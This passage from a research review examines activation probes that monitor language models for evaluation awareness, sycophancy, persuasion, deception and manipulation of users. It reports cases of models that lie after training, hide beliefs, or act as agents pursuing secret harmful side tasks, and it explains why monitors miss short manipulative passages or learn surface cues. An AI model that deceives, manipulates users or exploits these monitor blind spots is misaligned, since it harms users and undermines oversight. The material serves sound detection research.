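Researchers could count the heads with a version of the § experiment. They would train one copy of a model to print § when it believes it is being evaluated, and a second copy to print § when the user's message expresses unhappiness. In each copy, they would patch heads between prompts that do and don't produce the symbol. If the few-heads view is right, switching the symbol should require patching fewer heads in the first copy than in the second. A model with standard attention in every layer would suit this experiment better than Qwen3.5-27B. Researchers could also use the same activations to test the third prediction, by training probes on the heads and the residual stream with WildChat data and testing them on EvalAwareBench.

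### Why the probes are weak

Format cues are the best-supported explanation. They account for the word-count result in Qwen 14B and the first-word result in BBH, and probably for the reversed sign in Nemotron. They can make a probe look better than it is on one dataset and useless on the next, which is the pattern in most of these studies.

The term "evaluation awareness" also seems to cover several different things. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of it across their models, and only one of the 15 correlations between them was statistically significant. A model's ability to identify evaluations was almost uncorrelated with how well a probe could detect them from its activations (−0.11). In Olmo3-32B, the share of outputs with signs of awareness rose from 3.8 to 6.1 per cent in the last stage of training, although the evaluator direction hardly changed.

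In the § experiment, the symbol tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked that the question looked like a test question (rank correlation 0.42), but was slightly less likely on prompts where that model had suspected that someone wanted to evaluate its behaviour (−0.09). Recognising a test question hardly requires a second party, since a multiple-choice question looks like an exam whoever sends it, whereas suspecting an evaluator is relational. A direction that contrasts a user with an evaluator could therefore represent the relational kind of awareness well and still fail to predict the symbol, which mostly follows exam-style questions.

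The choice of token explains only some of the failures. Donnelly and colleagues compared 11 token positions, and at the position where the probes did best overall, the best probe was still at chance on both evaluation-awareness datasets. Nemotron's probe recovered some signal with a different read-out, but it was still not usable as a detector.

A few attention heads could still encode the relational part, but nobody has looked. That alone wouldn't explain poor performance by a probe on the residual stream, because a trained residual-stream probe detected sycophancy almost perfectly in a model where steering worked best at the heads. For someone building a detector today, finding those heads is probably less urgent than deciding which kind of recognition to detect and collecting examples that differ in that recognition but not in format.

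## Detecting manipulation with probes

A user can manipulate a language model, for example by persuading it to abandon a correct answer, or the model can manipulate the user. In the first case, a monitor looks for a change in the output the model is about to produce. In the second, the model's message may look harmless, and the evidence may be information that the model represents internally but leaves out of the message.

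### When the model is the target

Genadi and colleagues' probe could detect sycophancy in Gemma-3's residual stream, even though steering there had no benefit. Monitoring only requires reading a signal, so a developer can start with the residual stream without first finding the attention heads that control the behaviour. To warn of sycophancy in advance, though, the probe would have to work before the model has written an apology.

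The layer a probe reads also matters. In Llama-3, the decision head that Sun and colleagues identified writes the chosen option at the last token of the prompt, in layer 17. A probe would miss the choice if it read that token in layer 10, or if it read the end of the user's argument in layer 20. Just before layer 17, the argument's effect is at the option tokens.

Even in the right place, a probe might detect only the answer "D", and not that the user persuaded the model to choose it. A developer could run the question again without the user's argument and compare the two readings, but this would also flag cases where the user gave the model a good reason to change its answer.

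A sycophancy probe in an early layer may also flag ordinary agreement, such as agreeing with a user that Paris is in France. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compared difference-of-means directions for agreeing with a user who is wrong and agreeing with one who is right. The directions began to diverge around layer 10 and were almost unrelated by layer 25, where their cosine similarity was about 0.07.

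Reusing a steering direction as a detector is also risky. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), steering sharply reduced sycophantic agreement, while agreement with correct statements of hard facts stayed above 70 per cent. The activations for the two kinds of agreement occupied largely different subspaces, but the steering direction overlapped almost equally with both. The direction could therefore change sycophancy selectively without being a good detector of it.

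A probe that detects one kind of sycophancy may not detect another. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. In Gemma-3 12B, steering worked about as well across the two kinds as within each. In Llama-3.1 8B, it worked less well across kinds, with the largest change in the sycophancy rate falling from 59 to 19 points in one comparison and from 22 to 11 in the other. These results come from steering rather than probing, but they are a good reason to test a probe on both kinds.

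### Probes for persuasion

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, came closest to probing for manipulation of a user. They had GPT-4o write dialogues in which one party tries to persuade the other, then trained a logistic regression probe on the layer 26 residual stream of Llama-3.2-3B to predict whether the attempt succeeded. The probe needed only about 100 examples per class.

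The probe reached a perfect AUROC at the second-last turn of synthetic dialogues from another source. In conversations where one person asks another to donate to charity, it did best around the middle, when people usually say whether they will donate, and worse during greetings and goodbyes. A monitor that reads only the end of a conversation could therefore miss the most informative turn.

The probe detects successful persuasion, which can be honest. Llama was also reading dialogues it hadn't written, so its activations could reflect the persuader's intentions only as far as the text revealed them. Persuasion succeeded in most of the original human conversations used for testing, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write extra failures. This weakens the test because the label partly coincides with whether a human or GPT-4.1 wrote the text.

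### Probes for deception

There is much more work on deception, which overlaps with manipulation. An influential 2025 probe by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues contrasts the same factual statements after instructions to be honest or deceptive. It ignores the last five tokens of each statement, so it can't simply detect whether the statement is true. The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses with 1 per cent false alarms. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that the released code set the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole responses. Correcting this lowered the figure for role-played deception from 96 to 73 per cent.

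In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 versions of this probe on Gemma 2 9B. The wording of the two instructions explained 71 per cent of the variance in AUROC, against 3 per cent for the layer and less than 1 per cent for the choice of tokens. The contrast between the examples therefore mattered far more than where the probe read them, although the researchers tried only three layers and no individual heads.

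With the standard wording, the average AUROC over ten datasets was 0.69, and on one set of lies told under pressure it was 0.37, which is worse than guessing. Choosing the best wording for each dataset raised the average to 0.80, but the researchers made those choices after seeing the results. In one error, the model, in the role of a Boeing spokesperson, truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may have treated honesty as deceptive because the role called for a lie.

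Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested whether such failures mean that the residual stream lacks the signal. They trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1 8B, and it reached an AUROC of 0.71 on a dataset about concealing insider trading. They then used PCA to reduce the activations to 100 dimensions. A probe restricted to about 15 of these reached 0.93 with the same training examples. Although they used labels from the new setting to pick the dimensions, the result shows that the signal was present and that the original probe had given weight to the wrong dimensions. This supports the view that a concept can look weak in the residual stream because of how it is measured.

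Lies that a model learned to tell in training are harder to detect than lies it tells on instruction. Cooney and colleagues trained models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and deny it when asked. Their best probe uses the model's yes-or-no answer to a follow-up question about whether it has lied. Its AUROC fell from 0.87 on instructed lies to 0.75 on trained lies.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results. The researchers collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model has reason to believe is false. They trained probes that read six layers of the residual stream. After a response, they inserted a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's score for "Yes" with its score for "No", which removes some of the influence of the particular conversation.

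The researchers tested the probes on agents that had secret instructions to carry out a second, harmful task. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, slightly higher than the 0.977 of the best text monitor, which read only the agents' actions. The text monitors couldn't see the secret instructions, whereas the agents' activations could reflect them. But the researchers counted an agent's steps before its first harmful action as negatives, so a probe couldn't have scored this well by detecting the instructions alone.

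| Study | Training data | Where the probe reads the residual stream | AUROC on new settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | About 200 facts with two instructions | One layer, averaged over the response | 0.69 on average, 0.37 at worst |
| Yoo and Skapars | Role-played deception | One layer, averaged over the response | 0.87, 0.71 and 0.61 |
| Cooney and colleagues | Honest and false answers about cities | One layer, at the answer to a follow-up question | 0.75 on trained lies |
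| Hollinsworth and colleagues | 163,016 varied transcripts | Six layers, one or many tokens | 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of agent tasks |

These probes miss much of what people mean by manipulation. Hollinsworth and colleagues say they don't try to detect deceptive intent or statements that are misleading but true. A salesperson can manipulate a customer without saying anything false. Falsehood also doesn't depend on a second party, so detecting it isn't evidence that relational concepts are easy to read from the residual stream.

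### No probe on individual heads

All of these studies probe the residual stream. Nobody appears to have published a probe on individual attention heads to detect when a model is manipulating a user, or compared heads with the residual stream for this purpose.

Comparisons for other concepts don't settle where a manipulation probe would work best. Yeo and colleagues' trained probes predicted the trustworthiness of reviews at least as well from the residual stream as from the attention heads. For demographic identity, Robbani found that the best head in a layer beat that layer's residual stream at 183 of 186 points, but that comparison didn't use a trained probe.

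### Probes that learn which tokens to read

A manipulative remark may take up one sentence of a long conversation. An attention probe tries to find such passages by learning two sets of weights, $q$ and $v$. In its simplest form, its score for a text is

$$s = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(v \cdot x_j), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot x_j)}{\sum_k \exp(q \cdot x_k)}$$

where $x_j$ is the residual-stream vector at token $j$. The weights $v$ measure the concept at each token, and $q$ determines how much that token counts. Despite its name, this probe doesn't read the model's own attention heads. It adds a small attention step of its own on top of the residual stream.

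Averaging probe scores over a long text can hide a short manipulative passage. Suppose the probe scores of ten consecutive manipulative tokens average 5, those of all other tokens average 0, and individual scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the manipulation raises the average by 0.05, and the AUROC is 0.87. In a text of 100,000 tokens, the average rises by only 0.0005, and the AUROC falls to 0.54. If each text is instead scored by its highest average over ten neighbouring tokens, the manipulative passage scores about 5 in both texts, while the highest-scoring harmless passage scores about 1 to 1.4.

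In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) observed this problem with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, in which a harmful request was buried in computer code.

| How the probe combines tokens | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
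|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |

The ordinary attention probe learns which tokens to read, but it still missed most attacks. Training it on long prompts reduced its miss rate to 1.3 per cent but made training 22 times as expensive. Scoring the text in windows would suit a single manipulative remark, but when manipulation builds up through small compliments over twenty turns, there may be no window that stands out.

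Other comparisons are mixed. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) tested probes for conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Attention did slightly better than averaging overall, averaging did best with few training examples, and reading only the last token did consistently badly. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) found that attention probes were significantly better than linear ones at predicting false answers in advance. But in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention did worse than averaging at detecting unsafe text, especially in long responses. When positive examples are rare, an attention probe has little data for learning which tokens matter. Manipulation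 is probably rare in ordinary conversations, so a manipulation probe could have the same problem.

### When a probe learns warmth

Flattery is warm, so a probe trained on flattering manipulation may learn to detect warmth. Jaipersaud and colleagues saw a similar effect in a conversation where the listener refused to donate. The probe's estimated probability that persuasion had succeeded fell sharply at the refusal, then rose again when the two said goodbye with phrases like "Have a nice day!"

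Training data can introduce the same mistake. *AI Watchdog* (2026) presents a tool that warns users about manipulative chatbots and tests it on scripted conversations. To create a biased recommendation, the researchers told the chatbot to describe one option warmly in two or three sentences and the other in one plain sentence. The definition of this bias they gave the detector mentions "clearly warmer adjectives". This reasonably describes one sales tactic, but a probe trained on such examples could score well by detecting adjectives.

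Suppose 80 per cent of the manipulative messages in a dataset are warm, compared with 30 per cent of the honest ones. A probe that detects only warmth then has an AUROC of 0.75:

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7) = 0.75$$

The first term covers pairs in which only the manipulative message is warm, and the second gives half credit for ties. The probe's AUROC drops to 0.45 on manipulation that relies on guilt or threats if only 20 per cent of those manipulative messages are warm. The probe would also flag kind, honest messages.

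A developer who removed all trace of warmth from a probe might lose some real signal, because Sofroniew and colleagues linked positive emotion directions in Claude to sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* found that the direction for sycophantic praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with the direction for sycophantic agreement in every layer, so a probe that detects such praise well may still miss agreement with a false claim.

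A better test would hold warmth fixed and vary the intent. For example, the test could use a model that recommends phone plans. Its private notes always say that it should maximise commission and that the premium plan pays the most. In the honest version, the notes also say that the user needs fast data, which only the premium plan offers. In the manipulative version, they say that the user hardly uses data and is short of money. In both versions, the model's message is "You have great taste, and our premium plan has the fastest data."

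The wording is identical in both versions, so a probe that detects only warmth would have an AUROC of 0.5. The statement about the plan is also true in both, so a probe for false statements shouldn't separate them either. Researchers would then repeat the test with a cold message, "The premium plan has the fastest data", and check whether a probe trained on the warm pairs works on the cold ones. They would need many products and many descriptions of the user, because otherwise the probe could learn to detect words about money.

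Researchers would have to supply these messages, so the model wouldn't have chosen to manipulate anyone. A probe that passed would still need testing on messages that models wrote themselves. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) warns of a related problem in one test of its own deception data. The label matched the instructions behind the response almost exactly, so a probe could have recognised the instructions instead of the deception.

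Researchers could use the same examples to compare a relational concept with valence. They could train probes on every head and on the residual stream, first to separate honest from manipulative messages of equal warmth, and then to separate warm from cold messages with the same intent. If Overstreet is right, probes should detect intent in fewer heads than warmth, and they should detect intent better in those heads than in the residual stream.

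### Choosing a monitor

All three kinds of probe need little extra computation because they reuse activations that the model has already computed. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes need about a millionth of the computation of a monitor based on a large language model. The three kinds therefore differ much less in computation than in labelling and reliability.

| Monitor | Cost | Labels needed | Likely failure |
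|---|---|---|---|
| Trained residual-stream probe, averaged over the response | Very low | Dozens to hundreds for a first version | Learns warmth or format, and misses a short passage in a long text |
| Read-outs from a few heads | Very low to run, but requires a search over all heads | More, including a separate set for choosing the heads | Selects heads that did well by chance or only on the training task |
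| Probe that pools over tokens | Low to run, but long training texts are expensive | Usually more than for plain averaging | Reads the wrong tokens, or raises false alarms in long texts |

The entries for heads are partly inferred from results on other concepts, because nobody has tested heads on this task. Having few labels is a concern when choosing among many heads. If a developer scored 1,024 useless heads on 100 examples, the best would be right about 66 per cent of the time by chance. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) built concept detectors on the residual stream from as few as 64 labelled prompts. McKenzie and colleagues found that they could improve a probe by adding just 32 examples from the setting where it would be used.

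Developers can reduce the risk of choosing the wrong layer by reading several, which takes little extra compute. Beaglehole and colleagues found that combining layers beat the best single layer by 1 to 4.5 percentage points on three of four tests for false statements in Llama-3.1 8B, but did worse on the fourth. With this method, developers don't need to know which layer contains the heads that write the signal.

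However, a probe shouldn't be the only monitor. The best probe from McKenzie and colleagues caught 43 per cent of high-stakes conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. If a manipulation probe did equally well and one conversation in 1,000 were manipulative, it would raise 430 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones per million conversations. A larger language model could then check only the flagged 1 per cent. Kramár and colleagues did something similar for cyberattacks: their probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8 per cent to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide.

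The best first manipulation monitor is probably a probe trained on several layers of the residual stream, with a windowed version for long conversations. Reading individual heads would be worth the extra search if it detected manipulation better than this probe in new kinds of conversation where honest and manipulative messages are equally warm.
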